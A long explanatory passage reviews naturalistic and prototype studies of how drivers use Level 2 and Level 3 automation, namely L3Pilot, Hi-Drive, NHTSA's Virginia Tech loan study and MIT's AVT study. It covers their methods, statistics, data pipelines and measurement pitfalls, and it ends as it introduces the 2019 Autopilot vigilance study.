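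The even split on motorways in L3Pilot came from a test plan that needed manual driving as a baseline. It is therefore not comparable to the similar figure of 49.4% from euroFOT, which reflects thousands of decisions by German owners on their own journeys.

About 750 people took part in the road tests, some as drivers and others as passengers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot* (2021). Safety rules and the law limited what ordinary drivers could do in a prototype, and trained safety drivers were compulsory in certain situations. Safety drivers supervise the system, switching automation on when the test plan calls for it and taking over when the safety rules require it, so the data contain little evidence of how trust, boredom or convenience shape an owner's choices.

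Using ordinary drivers would solve only part of this problem. The manufacturers' prototypes worked only on certain routes, at certain speeds and in suitable weather. Participants on a test drive are also there to try the automation, and they do not use it on a regular commute, where they might get used to it or tire of it. Behaviour changes with experience, and *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* reports that as drivers repeatedly used a Level 3 motorway function, they trusted it more, spent more time on other activities, especially two-handed ones, and paid less attention to the road.

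L3Pilot therefore studied about 600 ordinary drivers separately, mainly in virtual environments and other safe settings. These studies can show how people respond to automation, but not how often they would choose to use it.

### What prototypes measure well

A test fleet is much better suited to studying the system itself. Researchers can compare how automated and manual cars follow traffic, merge or change lanes in the same kind of situation, and add those differences to simulations of whole road networks. They can also record each request to intervene and the conditions that led to it. In an L3Pilot study in Gothenburg, Chalmers researchers found that drivers took about 15 seconds after such a request to become as attentive to the road as in manual driving.

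The project's final evaluation concluded that the main benefit of Level 3 systems would be greater safety, and that the social benefits of a package of motorway, urban and parking functions would exceed its cost. These are forecasts about mature products, and they depend on an assumption about how often owners will use them.

### Sharing results without exposing the cars

L3Pilot's partners converted their recordings into a Common Data Format so that terms and units meant the same thing in all thirteen manufacturers' data sets. Each trip had one file with an agreed list of signals. Analysts at different sites could then run the same programs to detect driving situations and calculate performance indicators. According to Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot project open-sourced their log file format* (2020), the format builds on HDF5, an existing file type that many analysis tools can read.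 The project published the format for others to use.

A competitor could learn a great deal about a prototype's design from a second-by-second record of how it brakes and steers. Bellotti and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a chosen research partner analyzed the detailed data from a single site. Only summaries, such as averages and extremes for a trip or a lane change, went into a shared database.

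Data entered in the database could not reveal the test site, so partners left out clues such as dates and temperatures. They also had to exclude personal data and anything that would allow a detailed reconstruction of how a particular system behaved. Coded identifiers let the owners find, correct or delete their own entries without revealing them to anyone else. Bellotti and colleagues concede that a sufficiently sophisticated attack might still link data to a site.

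These protections let competitors cooperate, but they ruled out some research. Because the analysts merged results across sites, they could estimate the effect of a typical Level 3 system but could not determine which manufacturer's system issued takeover requests most often. Such differences matter for understanding delegation because people may rely far more on one design than another.

### Hi-Drive and the missing usage figure

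Hi-Drive took over L3Pilot's method and much of its data system in 2021. It aimed to widen the conditions in which automation works and reduce requests to intervene, using better positioning, machine learning and communication between vehicles and their surroundings. The consortium grew to 53 partners by the end, and ICCS's *Hi-Drive Final Event* (2025) puts the cost at €60 million. Hi-Drive's *Final Project Results* (2025) describes tests on motorways, in cities and in the arctic conditions of Finnish Lapland, with many of the trials in closed areas for safety.

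Hi-Drive also changed the baseline. Capello and colleagues explain that its experiments compared an automated prototype with the same kind of automation without the new technology. That is the right comparison for judging an improved sensor or radio link, but it moves the research further from the driver's choice between automation and manual driving. The project's reporting system recorded how long each activation lasted and how far the cars drove with automation on and off. These would be good measures of delegation in customers' cars, but in prototypes they mostly reflect the test schedule and the limits of the technology.

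Using simulations based on its test data, the project team estimated that 20% of fatal motorway accidents would be avoidable if 30% of the passenger cars in traffic were automated. The figure for cities was 22%. Connected Automated Driving's *EU Flagship project explores the diverse impacts of automated driving* (2026) also reports less favourable results: travel times up by as much as 4%, almost no change in carbon dioxide emissions, and a small number of new accidents when automated cars slow or stop before a person takes over.

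If 30% means cars that are driving themselves at a given moment, the share of cars equipped to do so would have to be higher. If owners used automation for half of their motorway distance, as the German drivers did with ACC, about 60% of the cars on the motorway would need the equipment. Owners might use a Level 3 system much more than ACC because it lets them do other things while the car drives, which ika (2025) lists among the main reasons people would adopt automation. Measuring how much they actually use it would require recordings of owners driving their own cars.

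## The United States government's study of Level 2 cars, 2016 to 2018

Between September 2016 and December 2017, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute lent each of 120 people in the Washington area one of ten cars for four weeks. All the cars could assist with steering and speed at the same time. NHTSA sponsored the study, its first of such cars in everyday driving. Russell and colleagues reported the results in 2018. The participants drove production cars on their own journeys and decided for themselves when to switch the assistance on, unlike the people in L3Pilot's prototypes.

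### Ten cars and 120 commuters

The team leased two cars of each of five models, which differed in how the steering assistance worked and what set off a request to intervene:

| Model | Steering from | How it comes on | What leads to a request to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Q7 | 40 mph | Automatically | Car detects no steering |
| Infiniti Q50 | 45 mph | Button | Car is about to cross a lane marking |
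| Mercedes E350 | 37 mph | Lever | No steering, then a 5-second visual prompt |
| Tesla Model S | 20 mph | Lever | No hands detected, then a 10-second visual prompt |
| Volvo XC90 | 40 mph | Automatically | No steering, then a 15-second visual prompt |

Most of these systems could not hold the car in the middle of its lane, and some steered only when the car neared a marking. Under SAE's definitions, ACC combined with that kind of steering is Level 1. Russell and colleagues chose not to classify the systems, so their figures for "both features" include some Level 1 driving. They also pooled the results for all five models, which hides any difference between, say, Tesla and Infiniti drivers. Tesla, Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and the parent companies of Audi and Infiniti were among the firms that reviewed the study's methods.

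Participants had to drive at least 60 miles each weekday, own a smartphone and pass a check of their driving record. The leased cars counted as state vehicles, so drivers had to meet the same standards as state employees, and the team acknowledges that this probably produced a safer group than average. Half were aged 25 to 39 and half 40 to 54, which left out people in their sixties, the heaviest users of ACC in the Michigan trial. Participants averaged 1,805 miles in four weeks, or about 23,500 miles a year, compared with the national average of 13,476 that Russell and colleagues had cited in planning the study.

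Drivers could earn up to $500, mostly for mileage, but were not paid extra for using the assistance. They also received a free pass for toll roads and express lanes, which gave them more chances to reach the speeds at which the systems worked.

Each loan began with about an hour and a half of paperwork and training, which the team modelled on what a dealer might offer. A researcher explained the controls, demonstrated the systems on the road, and rode along until the participant felt comfortable. The researcher also told participants to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and warned them that the systems might fail in conditions such as heavy rain, glare, curves and faded lane markings. About three in ten participants had previously driven a car with ACC or steering assistance.

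Five cameras filmed the road ahead, the driver's face, the hands and lap, the pedals and the view behind. A sixth filmed the instrument cluster, where icons show which systems are on. The researchers trained image-recognition software on each model's icons and combined its output with data from the CAN bus. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) applied the same technique to people's own cars in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, but had to exclude six cars because the software misread the icons.

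### A third of the miles and a sixth of the hours

The mileage divides as follows:

| Driving | Miles | Share of all miles | Share of miles at 40 mph or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features on | 70,384 | 32.5% | 43.1% |
| One feature on | 50,454 | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Neither on, 40 mph or more | 42,388 | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Below 40 mph | 53,359 | 24.6% | – |

The team treated all the slower miles as unassisted, although ACC worked from 20 mph in every model and the Tesla could also steer at that speed. The 32.5% may therefore be slightly low.

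These shares also depend partly on the cars' default settings. In the Audi and the Volvo, steering assistance came on by itself unless the driver had turned it off, so anyone who switched on ACC at highway speed would usually get both features. For some of the miles with one feature on, the driver probably hadn't decided to use it.

Dunn and colleagues re-analysed the same recordings by time. They counted 6,957 hours of driving, with both features on for 1,178 of them, or 16.9%. The two results agree, because drivers averaged about 60 mph with both features on and 31 mph overall:

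$$32.5\% \times \frac{31}{60} \approx 17\%$$

The participants let the cars control steering and speed for about a third of the distance but only a sixth of their driving time.

A companion study by the same team shows how much the share of miles driven with assistance can depend on the route and the instructions. Forty-eight people each drove a Tesla Model S on one round trip of about 250 miles, mostly on an interstate, and could use the assistance whenever they felt comfortable. They had both features on for 9,143 of 10,401 miles, or 88%.

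### When drivers switched the systems on

To see which conditions encouraged use, Russell and colleagues compared short clips of driving with both features, one feature or neither on. They used only clips recorded above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings, where drivers could have had both. An odds ratio above 1 means that drivers tended to have more of the assistance on:

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
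|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate or other controlled-access highway | Business or industrial area | 2.14 | 1.66 to 2.76 |
| Divided highway with uncontrolled access | Business or industrial area | 1.45 | 1.03 to 2.05 |
| Traffic that restricts manoeuvring | Freer traffic | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.96 |
| Rain | Clear weather | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| One-way road | Two-way road | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Rain reduced use of the systems much more than traffic did. Some of the rain effect may come from the cars, because a car's camera may not detect a wet lane marking that a person can see on video.

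Drivers also used the systems more on long trips. At least one feature was on in 71% of clips from trips averaging 33 minutes and in 85% of clips from trips averaging 159 minutes. The percentages depend on how many clips of each kind the team sampled, but the increase is still informative.

In 247 (19%) of the 1,295 clips with both features on, drivers used them in ways the manufacturers did not intend. Of these clips, 140 were on an unsuitable road, 81 were in rain and 45 showed the driver with both hands off the wheel; some clips fell into more than one category. Annotators saw no driver attach an object to the wheel to make the car register hands on it.

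### Twelve clips per driver

The team planned to draw 12 clips (epochs) per driver at each level of assistance, three from each week, or 1,440 per level. Some drivers did not do enough suitable driving, so the team got 1,295 clips with both features on, 1,083 with one and 1,052 with neither. Each clip lasted 15 seconds, from ten seconds before a randomly chosen moment to five seconds after. The clips total about 14 hours of video, or 0.2% of the time the participants spent driving.

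Spreading the clips across weeks lets researchers look for changes as drivers gain experience. But heavy and light users count about equally, so the percentages are not representative of assisted driving on the road.

Suppose one driver has assistance on for 20 hours and holds a phone half the time, while another has it on for one hour and never touches a phone. Twelve clips from each would show a phone in about six of 24, or 25%. On the road, phones accompany 10 of the 21 assisted hours, or 48%. To recover that figure, a researcher would weight each driver's rate $p_i$ by that driver's assisted hours $h_i$:

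$$\text{share of assisted time} = \frac{\sum h_i\,p_i}{\sum h_i}$$

Russell and colleagues report unweighted percentages. Estimating how much distracted driving happens under assistance would require weighted percentages, which could differ a good deal if heavy users behave differently from light ones.

Annotators recorded where the driver was looking throughout each clip, choosing from a list of locations such as the road ahead, a mirror, a phone or a passenger. They counted a look over the shoulder as off-road, even though careful drivers do this before changing lanes. Dunn and colleagues used a similar on-road and off-road split, but they also separated glances that serve driving, including looks over the shoulder and at the instrument panel, from those that do not.

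### Requests to intervene

The team sampled 449 requests to intervene and capped the number from each driver, so the total does not measure how often the cars issued them. In 331 cases (74%), the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Most of the cars monitored steering input, and a hand resting on the wheel on a straight road may provide too little. Participants often complained that the requests were confusing or annoying.

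In the other 118 cases, both hands were off the wheel. Annotators looked for the driver's first reaction in the next five seconds:

| First reaction | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reached for the wheel | 48 |
| Reached for the wheel and looked at the instrument panel | 31 |
| Looked at the instrument panel | 14 |
| Braked | 2 |
| None within five seconds | 23 |

The 95 drivers' reactions took 0.94 seconds on average, and in 83 cases a hand was back on the wheel after an average of 1.79 seconds. Both averages leave out the cases in which the driver did not respond in time. In 35 of the 118 cases, no hand returned within five seconds. Even if all 35 had returned at exactly five seconds, the average would rise to

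$$\frac{83 \times 1.79 + 35 \times 5}{118} \approx 2.7 \text{ seconds}$$

Some of those drivers may have had no reason to act, since the Infiniti's warning lasted only a second or two. The fastest recorded reaction took 0.03 seconds, which is too fast to be a response to a sound. The car gave no visual prompt beforehand, so the driver must already have been moving by coincidence.

Drivers responded to only 21 of 129 visual prompts (16%). This rate is a poor measure of how well the prompts work, because the team examined only prompts that came before a request. The sample therefore excluded any prompt that a driver responded to in time to prevent the request.

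Russell and colleagues attribute the long delays to drivers testing the systems, sometimes while explaining them to a passenger. They describe six cases in detail, all from the first week, in daylight and clear weather, with the driver looking ahead. In four, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel. Their explanation is convincing for these six, but they published no comparable detail on the other 29 cases in which no hand returned.

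### Crashes and near-crashes

The recordings contain five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes:

| Assistance | Crashes | Near-crashes | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features on | 1 | 12 | 0.18 |
| One feature on | 0 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Neither on, above 40 mph | 0 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Neither on, below 40 mph | 4 | 36 | 0.75 |

The one crash with both features on happened when a driver entered a bus-only lane and hit the gate at low speed. The driver had already overridden the assistance by braking. In nine of the 12 near-crashes with both features on, the driver braked hard behind another vehicle. None of the 71 events involved a request to intervene, so the alerts did not warn drivers of the dangers they met.

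Russell and colleagues found no significant relationship between assistance and the rate of events, but 13 events against seven are too few to show whether one exists. A simple calculation from the counts above 40 mph gives a rate with both features on that is 1.12 times the rate with neither, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with assistance halving the rate or more than doubling it.

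The re-analysis instead found a significantly higher rate of events when assistance was active, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), which summarizes it. Both analyses used 24 events with one or both features on. For comparison, Russell and colleagues used the seven unassisted events above 40 mph, while Dunn and colleagues used 30 in which the systems were available but off. Dunn and colleagues also calculated rates per minute instead of per mile, which makes assisted driving look worse relative to slower manual driving because it covers more miles in a minute. Because the result depends so much on the comparison, it is weak evidence in either direction.

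### Did drivers do more of other things?

Annotators saw the driver doing something besides driving in 60% of clips with both features on, 62% with one and 66% with neither. Differences at least this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.0506, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Russell and colleagues concluded that activities such as phoning and eating were unrelated to the use of assistance.

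The figures point towards fewer activities with assistance on, so a lack of data is unlikely to have hidden a general increase. Dunn and colleagues drew somewhat more clips from the same recordings and found a statistically significant difference in the same direction, although they did not adjust for traffic and weather as the original team had. Most of the gap comes from talking. Drivers were on a hands-free call in 5.8% of clips with both features on and 10.1% with neither. Dunn and colleagues found no significant difference between these conditions in tasks that occupied the eyes or hands.

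The sample is far too small, though, to compare rates of the most dangerous activities. Texting appeared in about five clips with assistance and four without, or 0.4% of each group, so the study could easily miss even a threefold difference.

The length of the clips affects the totals. In SHRP 2, annotators found another activity in 52% of six-second clips of ordinary driving. In this study, the overall figure was 62% with 15-second clips and 53% when the team shortened them to six seconds. Clip length cannot explain the results of comparing levels of assistance, since the clips were the same length at every level. But a yes-or-no count treats a touch of the radio and 15 seconds of typing as equal, so it would miss drivers who did the same things for longer with assistance on. The glance data partly fill this gap. During other activities, drivers looked away from the road 13.2% of the time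 with both features on and 11.7% with neither, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The list of activities also includes adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, a category that covered the central display too. Russell and colleagues interpret this activity as supervision of the assistance, which should make it more common with the systems on. It appeared in 17.7% of clips with both features on and 18.8% with neither. Elsewhere in their report the figures are close to 10%, again with little difference. These figures give little support to the supervision argument, and removing the category would lower the totals without revealing an increase. Better evidence comes from clips with no other activity, which contained eight glances of more than two seconds at the instrument cluster with both features on and one with neither.

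The low number of activities may also hide drowsiness. Dunn and colleagues found signs of drowsiness, defined as eyes closed for more than 12% of a one-minute recording, in 5.4% of clips with both features on. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports 3.4% for clips with neither on.

Novelty is the most serious reason to doubt that the result applies to owners. Dunn and colleagues also studied 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year. They took 200 clips in which both features were on and matched each one, by speed, time of day and type of day, to a clip in which the same driver could have used the features but did not. Owners were doing something besides driving in 58% of the assisted clips and 47% of the others. Their odds of doing something that occupied the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with assistance on.

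Dunn and colleagues suggest that people first learn and test a system, and only later come to rely on it too much. In the loaned cars, the relationship between assistance and other activities did not change over the four weeks, so if novelty was holding drivers back, its effect lasted longer than the loan. But owners differed from the drivers of loaned cars in more than experience. They had chosen their cars, received no training from the researchers and said at the outset that they trusted the systems. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, examined the effect of time more directly, using the loan study and a study of owners to follow changes over hours, days and months. Other long studies have since found that drivers' attention declines with experience.

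Russell and colleagues noted in 2018 that all five car models had already been developed further. *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems*, by Fincannon and Weaver, describes a newer NHTSA study with mostly 2023 models, including the Tesla Model 3 and Honda CR-V. The study's recordings are meant to be open to other researchers.

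## The MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study and its recording system

Russell and colleagues closely examined about 14 hours of clips from nearly 7,000 hours of driving. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to analyse whole trips, and planned to have software do most of the labelling. They formed the Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) Consortium with industry partners in 2015, according to MIT (2025). Recording began in January 2016, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

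### From crash clips to whole trips

Fridman and colleagues thought it might take decades for most cars to become fully autonomous. Until then, people would be supervising systems that did anything from almost none to almost all of the driving, and the team wanted to know how people did this. The team also wanted video for training computer-vision software. They originally called the project the Autonomous Vehicle Technology study, and changed "Autonomous" to "Advanced" when they widened it to include other vehicle technology.

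Unlike the 100-Car and SHRP 2 teams, the MIT researchers wanted to study uneventful driving closely, including when people switch assistance on, how long they leave it on, and where they look during quiet highway driving. Fridman and colleagues argued that researchers cannot know in advance which parts of the data to examine closely, because each finding may change what they should examine next. They therefore wanted to process all the video, several times if necessary.

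The approach is much better suited to studying ordinary driving than crashes. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the AVT recordings as mostly normal driving and reports that researchers still have very little data on abnormal events.

### Half a million miles and after

By early 2019, after 37 months, the team had recorded 122 drivers in 29 vehicles over 511,638 miles, collecting 7.1 billion video frames. SHRP 2 had covered nearly 70 times that distance. Of the 29 vehicles, 23 were Tesla Model S or Model X cars. The other six were two Volvo S90s, two Range Rover Evoques and two Cadillac CT6s, so results pooled across the fleet would mostly reflect Teslas.

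*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) puts the study's total mileage at more than 750,000 miles. MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) mentions hundreds of terabytes of data but gives no mileage.

Individual findings can rest on much smaller samples than these totals. Yang and colleagues used 678 hours of driving by 16 men. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) used 98 trips by two Tesla drivers, totaling about 97 hours.

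Outsiders can download only a little of the video. In 2020 MIT and Toyota released DriveSeg, a set of road scenes in which every pixel has a label such as "road" or "vehicle". MIT News reports that the part drawn from AVT data consists of 67 ten-second clips, or about 11 minutes of video. The data are free for non-commercial use, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. They are useful for training software to recognise a street, but not for finding out how much driving people hand over to assistance systems.

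### Owners for a year, commuters for a month

The study has two designs:

| | Owners' cars | MIT-owned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a year | About four weeks |
| Participants | Usually the owner or most frequent driver | Commuters who use particular highways |
| Main conditions | Allow installation, maintenance visits and data collection | Pass criminal-record and driving-record checks, complete training |
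| Strongest evidence on | Long-term habits | The first weeks with a new system |

The team recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and paid them for their time. People who volunteer through a car forum are probably keener on the technology than most buyers.

Borrowers get about 90 minutes of training, including at least half an hour on a highway with a researcher. They fill in questionnaires before and after the training and again at the end of the month, when researchers also interview them. The researchers ask nothing during the loan, to avoid repeatedly reminding people of the study.

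Lending cars to highway commuters favours heavy use of assistance, because they drive many miles where it can be used. In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the first 20 participants had to commute five days a week with at least 30 minutes of highway driving each way, while the last nine had to drive 100 highway miles a week. Most participants had never driven a car with ACC, so they suit a study of learning but differ from owners who have had it for years.

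### One trip through the system

When a participant starts the car, it begins sending messages over its CAN bus. A small circuit board in the trunk detects one particular message and switches on the logger, called RIDER. The equipment draws less than a tenth of a watt in standby, so it does not drain the battery.

The logger creates a folder for the trip and starts the cameras. There are usually three, which film the driver's face, the driver's body and the road. In some cars a fourth films the instrument cluster. The logger also stores sound, GPS position, motion-sensor readings and messages from the car's CAN bus. The team disabled the logger's ability to send anything on the bus, so that neither a fault nor a hacker could make it send commands to the car.

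Every reading gets a timestamp from the same clock. If the face video ran a second behind the CAN data, a driver who looked up just before taking back control would seem to have looked up afterwards.

During the trip, the logger sends short encrypted reports over the mobile network that include its temperature and free disk space, so staff can see which cars need repairs or a new drive. When the driver switches off the engine, the logger closes its files, and the circuit board cuts the power a minute later.

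At the lab, staff copy the trip's data to a server. Software repairs simple faults, such as an unfinished last line in a file, and discards trips that lack essential data, last under 30 seconds or never leave the parking space. It also removes trips on which MIT staff were taking the car to be washed or serviced.

The software then lines up the videos at 30 frames per second, starting when the last camera came on and ending when the first one stopped. Cameras may drop to 15 frames per second in the dark, so the software repeats frames to fill the gaps. It then matches each frame with the nearest CAN readings to produce a table with a row for every thirtieth of a second.

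### Reading the state of the assistance

A CAN message consists of an identifying number and some data, and carmakers publish little about what either means. A researcher may therefore record every message on the bus without knowing which bits show that lane centering is on. Fridman and colleagues store the raw messages so that they can decode them later if they work out what the bits mean.

The camera on the instrument cluster is another source of this information. For the Volvo S90, Reagan and colleagues used software to read the icons on the panel, much as the Virginia Tech team had done. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), which studied 14 people who borrowed Tesla Model 3s, took the state of Autopilot from the CAN bus.

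Researchers can use this column of the table to add up the miles driven with partial automation engaged and to find every disengagement. Any error in the column carries over to the share of assisted miles. Researchers also have to decide what counts as "on". For example, the Volvo's partial automation was sometimes switched on but temporarily inactive. Reagan and colleagues removed these periods, which made up only 0.7% of driving time.

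Cars from different makers also provide different signals. Yang and colleagues had sideways acceleration only for the Teslas and steering-wheel turning speed only for the Cadillacs. Two of their eight Cadillac drivers had no GPS data, which left only 140 of 214 takeovers usable for questions about location.

Other software labels the video. It estimates where the driver is looking from the face camera, posture from the body camera, and the position of roads and vehicles from the forward view. Some of these labels are only rough proxies for what researchers want to measure. For example, Yang and colleagues estimated how close traffic ahead was by how much of the middle of the picture vehicles filled, so a truck would seem closer than a motorcycle at the same distance.

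### Where the driver is looking

MIT researchers had developed their gaze software using data from an earlier highway experiment. *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement* (Fridman, Langhans and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sorts a driver's gaze into six regions: road, instrument cluster, rearview mirror, left, right and center stack (the screen and controls in the middle of the dashboard). The program finds the face in a video frame, locates features such as the tip of the nose and the jawline, and compares their arrangement with examples labelled by people. It then estimates the probability that the driver is looking at each region.

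The program's confidence is the highest probability divided by the second highest:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_{\text{highest}}}{p_{\text{second highest}}}$$

If the road gets 0.80 and the instrument cluster 0.05, confidence is 16. If they get 0.45 and 0.40, it is barely above 1, and the program can decline to answer. Accuracy depends heavily on whether it may do so, and on whether it has seen the driver before:

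| Version of the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on other drivers | 44.1% |
| Trained on three seconds per region from the same driver | 65.0% |
| The same, counting only confident answers | 91.4% |

Guessing would score about 17%, because the researchers tested the program on equal numbers of frames from each region. In the original video, the driver was looking at the road in about 90% of frames, so a program that labeled every frame "road" would have scored about 90% without detecting any glances away.

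The frames that the program cannot use are a more serious problem, because they are not a random sample. The program found a face in 88% of frames when the driver was looking at the center stack but only 47% when the driver was looking left, probably because turning the head hides part of the face. Looks to the left made up 2.1% of all labelled frames but only 1.3% of those with a detected face. A researcher who ignored the missing frames would conclude that drivers look left much less than they do.

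People also differ in how they look around. *Owl and Lizard* (Fridman, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared drivers who turn their heads, like owls, with those who move mostly their eyes, like lizards. Adding pupil position helped most with the lizards. With both head and eye information, and counting only high-confidence classifications, accuracy reached 94.6%, but the program could find a face and a pupil in only 61.6% of frames. It produced about 1.3 of these classifications per second. Morando and colleagues found that a typical glance away during a secondary task lasts about 0.8 seconds, so at that rate the program would miss some glances and mistime others.

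The team used deep neural networks to process the AVT recordings. These networks learn useful features from the images themselves, but they still need labelled examples, and people have to supply at least some of them.

### When a person has to check

*Semi-Automated Annotation of Discrete States in Large Video Datasets* (Fridman and Reimer, 2016) used 150 hours of face video that had taken 6,000 hours to label by hand, or 40 hours of work per hour of video. The AVT study had 2.2 billion frames of face video, roughly 20,000 hours. At the same rate, labelling where drivers looked would take about 800,000 hours, or 400 years of full-time work for one person.

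Their solution was to look for changes. A driver's gaze usually stays in one region for many frames in a row, so software that finds the moments when it moves can label everything in between at once. A person steps in when:

- the program detects a change but cannot confidently name the region before or after it, in which case the person gets five frames around the change;
- two neighbouring changes contradict each other, as when the driver's gaze apparently moves to the mirror and next moves away from the road, in which case the person gets every frame between them.

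The program also calculates the probability that the gaze stayed the same between two changes, and labels that stretch itself only if the probability is high enough. Two people label each doubtful frame, and a third settles disagreements. The program retrains on their labels after every 20,000 hand-labelled frames.

The researchers can choose how readily the program passes work to a person. At a cautious setting, it cut the manual work by a factor of 13, to about three hours per hour of video, with 99.1% accuracy. At the other extreme, it cut the work by a factor of 84, to about half an hour, with 91.2% accuracy.

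If the errors are spread evenly, the 8.8% error rate at the second setting amounts to more than five minutes of each hour. A driver who watches the road 90% of the time looks away for only six minutes of each hour, so the errors could be almost as large as the quantity the researchers want to measure. At the cautious setting, the errors come to about half a minute.

### Whether two people see the same thing

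The accuracy figures treat human labels as correct, so they are only as good as the agreement between annotators. The simplest measure is the percentage of frames on which two people agree, but this can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person had handed out the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 frames:

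| | Second annotator: road | Second annotator: away |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: road | 860 | 40 |
| First annotator: away | 40 | 60 |

They agree on 920 frames, or 92%. Each marked 900 frames as "road" and 100 as "away", so the expected agreement is

$$p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

This is much less impressive than 92%. Of the 140 frames that at least one annotator marked as "away", they agreed on only 60.

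Kappa can be lower when the judgements are harder. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, experts who scored videos of takeovers on a ten-point scale reached an average kappa of 0.44, using a version that gives partial credit for close scores. Kappa can also overstate agreement if it covers only events that everyone noticed. In a test of coding rules for *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving*, three people reached a kappa of 0.785 when classifying the events that all three had detected, but those were only 54.4% of the events.

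Studies of AVT video have checked their labels in different ways. Mueller and colleagues had a second annotator review 30% of the clips and an MIT specialist review another 10%. This catches mistakes, but a reviewer who sees the first person's answer may tend to accept it, and kappa requires independent labels. For *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024), three people independently judged whether each collision warning was valid, but only one judged when the driver was attending to the most important vehicle. Judging attention seems harder, and agreement can't be measured with only one observer.

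### Passengers and other drivers

Every participant signs a consent form approved by an ethics board. Passengers do not have to sign one, although the cameras have microphones and one camera films the cabin. In participants' own cars, labels on the windows warn people that the car is recording.

Other members of the household can join as secondary drivers. If someone who has not consented takes the wheel, the team deletes the trip. Participants can also ask the team to delete particular trips, dates or times. If they use this option to remove embarrassing trips, the remaining ones will make their driving look better than it was.

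### Carmakers as funders and users

The consortium pays for the research, and its full members may use the data for private purposes. In 2019 the members included Toyota, Volvo, Audi, Jaguar Land Rover and Google, according to Carrier Management (2019). Carrier Management (2023) names BMW, Honda, Nissan, Consumer Reports, and insurers such as Liberty Mutual and Progressive. Both lists are partial, and neither includes Tesla, which made most of the cars in the 2019 fleet. By 2025 the consortium had more than 25 members. Toyota, a founding member, told MIT that the data had helped it study how people really use ACC and lane centering.

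MIT's researchers can name the cars they study, unlike L3Pilot's analysts. MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024) lists comparing manufacturers' designs among the consortium's aims, with an emphasis on finding the best features of each.

The funding is not evidence that any result is wrong, and the 2019 overview states that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the members. Unpublished results are a greater worry. At the tenth anniversary, the consortium's founder, Bryan Reimer, said it had published selected results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others would change the overall findings. Companies also take part in the analysis. *Takeover Context Matters* argues for better driver monitoring, and four of its six authors worked for Seeing Machines, which sells driver-monitoring technology.

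### When the system changes during the study

Software updates can change a driver-assistance system during a study that lasts for years. Volvo dealers updated the software in MIT's two S90s in June 2017 and July 2018 without the researchers asking. The paperwork confirmed the first update but gave little detail, so a researcher drove one of the cars and found that it now kept steering in places where it had previously stopped steering, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.

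Reagan and colleagues split their 29 drivers into three groups by the software they had used. On limited-access highways above 25 mph, the first group had ACC or partial automation on for about 17% of the time, the second for 18%, and the third for 56%.

Nobody can say how much of the increase in use came from the second software update, because other things changed at the same time. The researchers had changed the training, so earlier participants heard mostly about the system's limits, while the third group heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The third group had also met a different commuting requirement, and drove more than twice as many hours as either of the others. The first update seems to have made little difference to use.

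Tesla sends software updates over the air, and much more often. Mueller and colleagues list 12 software versions that ran on their cars during the study. They did not try to determine how each version changed drivers' behaviour, and 14 drivers would hardly have been enough to do so.

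## The 2019 Autopilot study and the dispute over driver vigilance

In 2019 Lex Fridman, who then led the MIT project, and his colleagues reported that people using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, had responded in time to every difficult situation the team examined. Many researchers expected people supervising such a system to become complacent. The Autonocast podcast episode *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study* describes the finding as contrary to all the existing research.

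NASA researchers studying highly automated cockpits found that the more reliable the automation was, the harder it was to monitor, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement.

### What the researchers counted

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* used recordings of 323,384 miles of driving, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by a reader named Rei on the technology site Slashdot. Drivers had Autopilot on for 34.8% of those miles, or about 112,500. Annotators examined 18,928 periods in which Autopilot disengaged. They noted whether each contained a "tricky situation", a challenging scenario that could in theory lead to a crash, and whether the driver anticipated it or responded in time.

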